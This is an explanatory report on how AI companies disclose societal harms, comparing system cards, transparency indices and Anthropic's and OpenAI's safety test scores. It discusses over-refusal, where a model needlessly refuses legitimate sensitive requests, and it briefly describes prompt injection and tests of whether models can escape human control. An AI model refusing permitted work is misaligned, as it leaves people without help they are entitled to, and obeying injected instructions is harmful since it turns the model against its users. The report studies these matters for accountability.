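# How specific and actionable frontier AI companies' reports on societal harm are

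## What do AI companies publish about societal harm, and how can a disclosure be judged?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Hundreds of millions of people use their products for work, study, advice and companionship, and some use them to cheat or frighten others. The companies write about the resulting harm in several kinds of document, and a fact missing from one may appear in another.

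### Five kinds of document

| Document | Contents | Who writes it, and for whom | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card (or model card) | A new model's tests, known limits and safeguards | Research and safety staff, for customers, researchers and regulators | With the model |
| Usage report | Statistics on what people do with the AI | Research staff, for economists, policymakers and the press | At intervals, whether or not there is a new model |
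| Threat report | Cases of misuse, and how the company stopped them | Investigators of misuse, for security professionals and governments | At intervals, often of some months |
| Policy paper | The company's view of a problem and of what governments should do | Policy staff, for legislators and regulators | Usually while a law or consultation is open |
| Investor filing | The company's finances and whatever might damage them | Executives and lawyers, for people who may buy shares | Before a public share sale, then on a legal timetable |

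System cards can be book-length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the reported tests itself. Cards can also change after publication, so anyone quoting one should note the version's date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month. One entry corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because OpenAI had set the test up wrongly. OpenAI also issued a shorter *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, a page of seven points.

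Usage reports are mostly about activity. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of the Partnership on AI, lists what such a report might contain: use by country, sector and purpose, total time spent chatting, and the products that other firms build on the model. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. The paper gives Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude in their work, as an early example. Usage data can supply the denominator for a rate of harm, but not the count of harms. For example, a company may know how many people ask its chatbot for medical advice without knowing how many got bad advice.

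Threat reports describe real cases of harm or attempted harm, but the company picks the cases, so readers can't tell from them how common such cases are. Pratt and Tanjaya would like companies to publish summaries of all their safety incidents and rule violations, along with how they responded.

Policy papers sometimes contain a standard that readers can hold a company to. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to make AI developers accountable, and its *AI System Disclosures* (2024) quotes OpenAI's reply. OpenAI argued that published documents should usually analyze the impacts of a whole system, including how people use it and how the company watches for abuse. It thought it "reasonable for external stakeholders to expect information on these topics".

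Investor filings exist to protect people who buy shares, and they are required to include material information, meaning anything whose omission could reasonably change a reader's decision. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects alongside those of its stockholders. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti doubts that the filing does much for the people affected, objecting that Anthropic lists harms such as job displacement as possible costs to itself but does not count the costs to everyone else.

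### History: where model cards and system cards came from

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed model cards, standard documents that would accompany each model and give its intended uses, its performance for different groups of people, and its caveats. Meta introduced system cards in February 2022, reasoning that a product usually chains several models together and that a card for one of them gives an incomplete picture. The same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. The two terms now mean nearly the same thing.

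Google, OpenAI and Meta all cited the Mitchell paper in their documents, but NTIA found that the contents varied a great deal. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the share of training data from each source, but its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of public data. NTIA argued that such differences make it hard for readers to compare models, or to tell what a company is hiding from what it doesn't know. The people who wrote to the agency also disagreed about who the disclosures were for. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted disclosures an average person could understand, the Association for Computing Machinery had experts in mind, and researchers at Berkeley complained that long cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people".

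### What counts as societal harm

Societal harm is harm to people, groups or institutions from the ordinary use or misuse of AI at scale. Examples include distress, discrimination, fraud, job loss and pollution. Scale matters because a fault that affects one user in ten thousand looks like bad luck in a small product, but affects 10,000 people in a product with 100 million users.

Researchers draw the boundaries differently. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded the detail of 186 developers' release reports on a scale from 0 to 3, and they note that no taxonomy of social impacts has wide acceptance. They settled on seven categories:

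- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A developer can often assess all seven without knowing where the model will be used. Reuel and colleagues set aside a further level, the effects on people and society after release, such as lost trust or widening inequality. They use bias as an example. A researcher can measure skewed outputs in the model itself, but has to study the places where people use it to show that those outputs lead to systematic discrimination. Much of what the public worries about, including job loss, belongs to this second level.

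The same documents give more space to catastrophic risks, chiefly that a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a devastating cyberattack, or escape human control. Anthropic's September card has an 18-page chapter on harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections, and 27 pages on the welfare of the model itself. OpenAI's Astra card has six pages in its main chapter on unsafe answers, about three more on health, and 28 on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Page counts are a crude measure, since some tests take longer to explain than others, but the order of chapters in the newest cards follows a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement near the start. Anthropic's November card also puts catastrophic-risk and cyber tests before "Safeguards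 and Harmlessness", judging by the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

A more revealing difference is how Anthropic uses the results. It tests for weapons risk against thresholds it set in advance. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It chose its biological safeguards based on that judgment. For harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias, the card's summary compares the model with its predecessor and calls the results "mixed". Readers learn whether the model got better or worse, which is useful, but not what result would have been bad enough to delay the release.

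The two kinds of risk sometimes overlap. For example, Anthropic tests whether its model can run an online influence campaign by itself, which is relevant to both elections and one of the company's thresholds for severe risk.

### A three-part test

Readers can judge a disclosure in any of the five kinds of document by whether the company names the harm, measures it, and states a response. A disclosure can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them.

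A disclosure should **name the harm** by saying what happens and to whom. "Misuse" and "sensitive content" are broad categories that don't help a reader picture anyone being hurt. OpenAI was more specific in October 2025, when it defined a new mental health test as covering conversations with signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. It also helps to explain how the harm happens, because someone misled by a chatbot needs different protection from someone defrauded by a criminal using one.

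**Measuring it.** There are five things to check:

- *Unit.* The figure may refer to users, conversations or messages. A few heavy users can make a problem look large in messages and small in users.
- *Method.* Someone, or some piece of software, decided which cases counted.
- *Denominator.* A thousand banned accounts could be most of the offenders or hardly any.
- *Uncertainty.* A range shows how far chance could have moved the number. OpenAI prints such ranges for some of its Astra tests.
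- *Comparison.* The figure needs an earlier one, or another model's, obtained in the same way. OpenAI warns that scores from its older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its rules, graders and test sets keep changing.

A percentage reduction is hard to judge without the starting rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent. An 80 percent reduction could be a fall from 50 responses in 100 to 10, or from 5 in 10,000 to 1.

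**Stating a response.** A disclosure can be judged by whether it states what the company changed, when, with what result, and what the reader can now do. The addendum covers the first three. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 and published scores from before and after the update. In the summary of its card for two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported worse answers to users talking about suicide and self-harm, and said that new standing instructions to the model on claude.ai had largely dealt with the problem. The summary names the harm and the response, but describes the size of the decline only as "some regressions".

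A disclosure is actionable if it lets a reader decide or do something differently, and it can do this without any numbers. Soon after launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI explained that when users were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could ban accounts and might refer an imminent threat to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police. A user or a worried parent could act on that information. A researcher studying whether the arrangement worked would also have needed the number of cases reviewed and their outcomes.

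Two invented sentences about the same harm show the range. The first is vague:

> *Invented:* "We take financial fraud seriously and continue to invest in robust safeguards against misuse."

The second is specific:

> (This example is invented.) "In a random sample of 500,000 conversations from March 2026, our model wrote a message posing as the recipient's bank in 60 (1.2 per 10,000; 95% interval 0.9 to 1.5). Using the same method, we measured a rate of 2.0 per 10,000 in September 2025, before we began blocking such requests on January 12. Banks can download the most common wordings to warn their customers."

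The first sentence barely passes the opening question. It names a harm, fraud, but not the victims or the method, and it includes no figure or dated change. It is boilerplate, wording that would fit any company in any year. The second sentence gives details that a bank's fraud team could use the same day: who is at risk (bank customers), how often the model helped, and what the company changed and when.

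The specific sentence still leaves out who or what sorted the conversations. It counts messages written, and nobody knows how many people lost money to them. The fall might also have come from fraudsters moving to a rival's model, in which case fraud itself may not have fallen. A reader can raise these objections because the sentence is specific enough to check, which the vague one is not.

### Offline evaluation and online measurement

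Numbers about harm come from two quite different procedures, and mixing them up is probably the easiest mistake to make with a system card.

In an offline evaluation, the company runs the model on a prepared set of prompts, usually before release, and has people or another AI model grade the answers. In online measurement, the company examines real conversations after release and estimates the prevalence of something, which is the share of users, conversations or messages in which it appears. Offline evaluations are good for comparing two models, since both can be given the same prompts, but they don't show how often such prompts come up in real use.

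On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published both offline and online figures about mental health. The offline figures, in the addendum, show that the share of answers on the new test free of content that OpenAI's rules disallow rose from 0.273 for the August version of the model to 0.926 for the October version. OpenAI had built the test around cases its existing models were handling badly, so a low starting score was to be expected, and it cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The online figure, reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, was that 0.07 percent of users, or 700 in every million, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

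The online figure and the offline score can't be combined to estimate how many people in such a state get a bad answer. That number is the number of users, times the share who show signs, times the share of *those* who get a bad answer in real use. The online figure gives the second term, but the offline score doesn't give the third because it comes from deliberately hard cases. If the August model's failure rate on the exam (about 73 percent) held in ordinary conversations, about 510 of the 700 would have had a bad answer, compared with 35 if the true rate were 5 percent. The two published figures don't show which estimate is nearer, and neither measures how many people ended up worse off.

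Test scores can differ from real-world performance for other reasons too. OpenAI ran its main Astra safety tests on the model without the product's extra protections, so the product may perform better than the model did in the tests. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Tests can also overestimate safety, because a prepared set of prompts leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of.

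Online measurement depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a sign of mania in a typed message, and it misses people who hide their distress. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Other researchers can rerun an offline test if the company releases the prompts, but the company keeps the conversations behind an online figure. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest building tools for sharing activity logs with trusted third parties, who could do the analysis themselves.

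## What have systematic studies of company reporting found?

Several groups of researchers have scored many AI developers' reports on criteria similar to the three-part test. They mostly agree that developers disclose little about societal harm, but their headline numbers need careful reading because a few compare unlike things.

### How much detail developers give

The study closest to the subject is the one by Reuel and colleagues, whose 186 release reports date from between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. The researchers also collected 248 sources from after release, most of them third-party, meaning that someone other than the model's developer did the work. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each report in seven impact categories:

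- **0:** no evaluation, or only a generic remark
- **1:** a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias
- **2:** a concrete result, such as a score on a named test, with little about the method
- **3:** enough about the method and its limits for a reader to understand the result

For environmental impact and financial cost, a developer could score a 1 just by disclosing which chips it used or how long they ran, since an outsider could use that to estimate the impact or cost. When two volunteers scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85 percent of the time.

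First-party reports, written by the developers themselves, averaged 0.77, while third-party reports averaged 2.64. The table shows the share of release reports that scored 0 in each category and the average scores of four large companies.

| Category | Reports scoring 0 | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
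| Unequal performance | 65% | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Data and moderation labor | 92% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| All seven | 67% | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The most common score by far was 0. Only 15 release reports (8.06 percent) included anything about the people who label data and moderate content, and no third party had studied those workers' conditions.

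The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is real but smaller than it looks. A developer that doesn't mention privacy gets a 0 for it, while a university group that studied only bias seems to get a score for bias and no zeros for the other six categories. Without the zeros, the release reports average about 1.7, based on the published tables, so when developers do raise a subject, they typically give something close to a bare number. The third-party papers also had an advantage because Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed ones, and reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

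The 0.77 figure probably makes the reports released with a model look better than they are. Release reports alone average about 0.56, and the higher figure appears to include results that developers published later, which tend to be fuller. For example, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 with no report and published fairness results a year and a half later, when a customer worried about fairness would already have chosen a model.

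Outside researchers can fill only some of the gaps in company reporting. They had produced 101 results on sensitive content in Anthropic's models and none on those models' environmental impact. Anyone with an account can test what a chatbot says, but estimating its carbon emissions requires computing data that only the developer and its suppliers have.

Anthropic had the lowest average of the four companies, even though its recent cards are long. This is partly because all seven categories count equally, and Anthropic scored 0 for environmental costs and for labor in all nine of its releases. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI on sensitive content. Meta ranked second largely because of its score for environmental costs. Without that category, its average would be 0.92, not far above OpenAI's 0.82.

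The averages also cover years of releases, 17 of them in OpenAI's case, so they don't show whether a company's reporting has improved or got worse, which a customer choosing a model today would want to know. A company that scored 2 on each of its first four releases and 0 on each of the next four would average 1, and so would a company that did the reverse. Reuel and colleagues finished searching in October 2025, so the scores exclude the long cards published in 2026.

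A developer can also score highly with a poor test, because Reuel and colleagues scored whether developers had reported an evaluation and in how much detail, not whether it was sound. They point out that a bias test that recognizes only two genders leaves out nonbinary people, but a developer that described such a test thoroughly could still get a 3. They also excluded effects on society after release, so a company could get full marks in all seven categories without mentioning job loss.

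### Whether reporting is getting worse

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, most of all on environmental impact and bias. Their quarterly averages vary too much to establish a decline on their own. The average score for release reports fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.61 in the next quarter, and rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the next. The 1.25 average covers only four releases, so it depends heavily on which companies released models that quarter.

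Grouping the same figures by year gives a steadier picture:

| Year | Releases | All seven categories | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

The large fall in environmental reporting continued into the last quarter, when the score was 0.18. The trend in bias reporting is less clear, because its score recovered to 1.09 in that quarter. The mix of developers also changed over these years, and newcomers that publish almost nothing would lower the average even if other developers' reporting stayed the same.

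Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early OPT model and the first two generations of LLaMA, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of whether a company discloses a particular piece of information. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023, but this does not necessarily mean that disclosure collapsed. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

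But only 9 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index were unchanged. Another 55 were new, and 36 were revised versions of old ones, often stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but Wan and colleagues decided that such descriptions were not useful.

The set of companies in the index also changed. The four new ones (xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba) averaged about 21 points. The nine companies in both editions lost about six points on average, on harder questions, which is roughly a third of the headline fall. Of these nine, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and four others lost fewer than ten each. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, and IBM gained 31.

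Scores also depended on whether companies participated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30 percent did in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to compile the report from public documents. Those reports scored about half as high as the ones companies wrote, partly because a company can use its own report to release facts that outsiders could not have found. But a company that declines to take part may well be more secretive in general, and refusing itself reduces transparency.

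The strongest evidence of decline comes from a few cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained that it used reviewers and automated classifiers to enforce its usage rules, and that it could warn, suspend or ban repeat offenders. Its card for o3, a later model, had much less on enforcement. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behavior it had considered for Llama 2, including defamation, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, but Wan and colleagues found no such list for Llama 4. These cases show that some companies became less open about harm. They can't show how much less open the industry became, and the 18-point drop shouldn't be taken as a measure of that.

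### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about why the gaps exist. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits, two at universities and one at a civil society group. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, so their answers offer possible explanations but may not represent the industry as a whole.

Interviewees repeatedly mentioned reputation, which can encourage companies to report on some harms and discourage them from reporting on others. An academic said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it already features in corporate risk management, whereas bias and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass them. This fits the scores, which show that release reports cover sensitive content more often than any other category. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that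 firms reported nothing about their environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad.

Another company employee said that bias got reasonable consideration but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". They also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That would explain why a company tests what its customers ask about and neglects harm to people who aren't its customers, such as data workers.

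Some interviewees gave the more sympathetic reason that nobody has good methods for evaluating these harms. Bias depends on context, designing a new evaluation takes a long time, and one nonprofit lacked the staff to do it. This explanation is plausible for privacy and labor, where even willing developers have few existing methods to copy. It's weaker for environmental impact, which developers reported much more fully in 2022. Still, developers that rent their computers may struggle to estimate emissions, which depend partly on where the electricity comes from. One interviewee complained that some providers won't reveal even a data center's zip code.

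Companies also gave the makers of the transparency index reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Wan and colleagues record the same boilerplate reply from Anthropic, that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive position and intellectual property. Google gave different reasons for different questions, and they are specific enough for a reader to dispute. For example, it said that details of its computing could help rivals copy its methods, and that there is no industry standard for measuring environmental impact.

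Wan and colleagues think scores vary so much because companies choose how much to disclose. If IBM can disclose nearly everything, they argue, market conditions don't force other companies to keep quiet. This seems partly right, but IBM's position is somewhat different. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and so ask for assurances. A company with a hugely popular chatbot has more to lose from publishing bad results, and fewer of its customers would read good ones.

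### What companies disclose about use and its effects

Three groups of indicators in the index cover what happens after release, which Reuel and colleagues left out.

The first, usage data, has five indicators, including how much people use the model, what they use it for, and in which countries. The average company satisfied 25 percent of them. Anthropic satisfied 60 percent, partly because it published an analysis of a million conversations, while Google and Meta satisfied none. No company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use, so readers cannot calculate how common any harm is relative to total use.

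Companies satisfied 29 percent of the seven indicators on impact. These cover which products use the model, how many people use those products each month, how use is split between consumers and businesses, which businesses and governments are the biggest customers, and whether the company has assessed the model's benefits. None requires an assessment of harm, so a company would get no credit on these indicators for estimating how many people its model had misled or defrauded.

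The seven indicators on monitoring are more relevant. They include reporting of misuse and security incidents, rewards for people who find flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, and a summary of user feedback. The average score was 43 percent, with OpenAI at 71, Anthropic at 57, Google at 43, Meta at 29 and xAI at 0. A separate indicator on acceptable use covers statistics on how often the company enforces its rules.

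A company that knows little can still score well under the scoring rules. Wan and colleagues give a point to a developer that admits it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it. That is fair to a business like Writer, whose customers run the products and see the conversations. But Writer's 100 percent for usage data may partly reflect candor about what it doesn't know, and a reader still couldn't find out how people use the model.

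A more serious gap for anyone interested in societal harm is that no indicator covered effects on users' mental health. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they also note that OpenAI disclosed much more on the subject than Anthropic did. They are referring to OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, which meets every part of the three-part test but added nothing to OpenAI's 35 points.

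IBM earned its point for evaluating risks by publishing scores for seven harms, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. The scores come from offline tests, so they don't show whether the model has ever deceived anyone.

### Risks that developers name and harms that people report

Another way to judge disclosures is to compare the harms developers write about with the harms that occur. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues tried this in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, using about 460,000 model cards from July 2024 or earlier. The cards came from Hugging Face, a website where developers of all sizes share models.

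Only 14 percent of the cards had a section on risks or limitations, down from 17 percent in 2022. Most of those sections held no real information, and on about 53,000 cards the developer had left the site's template text in place. Fewer than 10,000 cards, about 2 percent of the total, named any risk. Ninety-six percent of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others.

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract and sort the risks from the cards that listed any, and checked samples by hand. They used the same method to sort 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports.

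| Type of risk or harm | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of control over decisions | under 1% | 2% |

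Developers seem to write mostly about problems they can see while building a model, such as skewed outputs and errors. These problems account for about half of the recorded incidents. Developers' reports differ markedly from the incident record on malicious use, especially fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone make up 15 percent of incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

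Even when developers hinted at such dangers, they were rarely specific. The card for one text-to-video model listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. Rao and colleagues object that realistic faces could lead to many different harms and that the entry doesn't help anyone prevent them. In other cards, developers warned only that the model "makes mistakes". These warnings barely pass the first part of the three-part test.

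The incident figures show roughly what goes wrong, but not how often. A deepfake of a politician makes a good news story, whereas someone whom a biased system rejects for a job may never find out, so discrimination is probably underreported. Slow changes such as job loss produce hardly any "incidents". Academic researchers gave 18 percent of their attention to economic and environmental harm, which accounted for 4 percent of incidents, and Rao and colleagues regard that as foresight. The database also covers AI of every kind, including a warehouse robot that injured workers by puncturing a can of bear spray.

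The cards are also limited evidence about frontier companies in particular. Most come from individuals and smaller developers, and the catalog leaves out documents that companies publish elsewhere, such as the threat reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe fraud. It is safer to conclude only that model cards alone give a poor idea of how people use AI to hurt each other.

### What outsiders can check

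Even a detailed disclosure can be impossible for readers to verify. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation. Three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence that their safeguards worked, but Wan and colleagues found no company whose safeguard tests an outsider could rerun.

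The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reached a similar view by reading a few cards closely. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers reviewed the documents but didn't test the models. They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, which depended on in-house testing tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and whether a model had seen test questions during training, though it had stopped disclosing some details about the latter.

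The CAISS researchers' sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, that Mythos 5 was worse than earlier models in several respects. These included its handling of self-harm and its resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and consider the problem common to the leading companies. Michael Riegler, who led the analysis, is also one of the many coauthors of the study by Reuel and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.

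Whether a company has reported a result prominently enough is a matter of judgment. Anthropic mentioned the decline on self-harm in the card's summary, where readers could easily find it, but didn't say there how large it was.

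## Which societal harms do system cards measure, and what do the scores tell a reader?

The long system cards of 2026, which came out too late for most of those studies, contain many more figures about harm. Anthropic repeats a standard set of tests from card to card, covering harmful requests in general, child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, stereotypes and elections. OpenAI tests its models on difficult requests from real use and, separately, on how they treat users under 18. Google DeepMind gives much less detail. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a few overall scores for how well the model follows the company's content rules. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is narrower, describing a test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes.

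The table applies the three-part test to some of these disclosures.

| Company and model | Harm named | Measured? | Response stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Poor answers about suicide and self-harm | Yes, though the summary gives no rate | New instructions on claude.ai, and work on future training |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Risks to children | Yes, with margins of error | Instructions on claude.ai and other safeguards |
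| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Political bias | Yes, against Opus 5 | None in the summary |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Harm to elections | Yes, against Opus 5 | None in the summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Poor answers to people in distress | Yes, before and after an update | An update to ChatGPT's default model |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Unsuitable answers to under-18s | Yes, with six tests | Age-appropriate limits on answers |
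| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Breaches of content rules, all together | Only as a change from the last model | A judgment that the change is "non-egregious" |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Help with child sexual abuse material or self-harm | Yes, with a refusal test | Measures to make the model refuse |

Most of the entries in the third column begin with "yes", but the measurements behind them differ so much that each needs some explaining.

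### One model with two very different scores

Anthropic's broadest test sends the model single messages asking for something harmful, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The score is the share of answers that did not help with the harm. Anthropic reports it both for the bare model, which other companies' software reaches through the API, and for claude.ai, its consumer product. In claude.ai, the model also gets a system prompt, which contains Anthropic's standing instructions on how to behave.

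The table gives those scores alongside results from long simulated conversations about child safety. Higher is better throughout. Mythos 5 isn't available on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests, API | Harmful requests, claude.ai | Child safety conversations, API | Child safety conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
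| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 88% (± 5) | 98% (± 2) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | – | 89% (± 5) | – |

On the API, Fable 5.1 gave some harmful help in about 5.3 of every 100 cases, the worst result of the five models. On claude.ai it did so in about 0.5 of every 100, a third of Opus 5's rate. So which model is safer depends on where someone uses it. A business that builds its own app on the API can't rely on the 99.53 percent score from claude.ai, because it has to write its own instructions. The two scores together are therefore more actionable than either would be alone.

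Anthropic ran the tests behind both columns without some of the protections it uses in practice, such as automated checks on live conversations and later investigation of misuse, so the scores don't fully reflect the finished product.

The margins of error are useful too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the 0.15-point gap between their API scores is presumably noise. The drop of more than two points from either of them to Fable 5.1 is too large to be noise. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts alongside the results, and it refers readers to its Opus 5 card for most of the method.

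A model could get a perfect score on this test by refusing everything, so Anthropic also counts refusals of sensitive but legitimate requests. Fable 5.1 refused none of these on the API and 0.34 percent on claude.ai. Even a rate this low can mean more needless refusals than harmful answers prevented, because legitimate requests are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 legitimate sensitive requests for each harmful one. For every 100 harmful requests, the instructions on claude.ai would then prevent about 5 harmful answers and cause 34 needless refusals. That may still be a good trade, since a needless refusal usually wastes a minute of someone's time and a harmful answer can do much more damage. Readers can't judge this from the test scores alone, because the scores don't show how common each kind of request is.

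### Who decides what a safe answer is

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give practical details. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted answers like this as failures, even though many discouraged drug use.

Many people who work in drug services would call advice on safer injection good practice. Anthropic grades so strictly because it wants to see as many kinds of potential failure as possible. That makes sense for engineers looking for faults, but it means the 5.3 percent can't be read as the share of answers that would have hurt someone.

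The pattern has appeared in several cards. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction. Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, it reported that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, again mainly because of answers about illegal drugs. These scores could mean either that the models have a fault Anthropic finds hard to train away, or that the models and the graders apply different standards for what helps a drug user.

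OpenAI's scores on mental health have drawn the opposite complaint. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's card, Mowshowitz objects that the card's measures of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm check only whether the model broke OpenAI's policy. Mowshowitz most wants to know whether the answer helped or hurt the user. A reply with only a helpline number and a polite refusal to talk might break no rule and still leave a desperate person feeling dismissed. Readers need to see some of the graded answers to tell how often unhelpful replies like this pass, or how often useful ones fail a stricter test. Anthropic's example of the injection is more informative about this than a more precise score would be.

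### Distress and self-harm

Anthropic's immediate remedy for Fable 5's decline on suicide and self-harm was to add new instructions on claude.ai. In the same June card, Anthropic said it was also working on the problem in the training of future models, which readers can check in the next card.

The Fable 5.1 card suggests that the work was unfinished three months later. In long conversations on the API, the new model performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The claude.ai instructions improved results across subjects, and Anthropic names suicide and self-harm among the areas where they helped most. The model still seems to have relied a good deal on those instructions. A person who talks about suicide to another company's app built on the same model may therefore get less careful answers, unless that company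 has written good instructions.

Long conversations matter here because people in distress rarely state everything in one message. To build a test with a long conversation, Anthropic's policy experts describe an invented user's persona, goals and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes that user's messages. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

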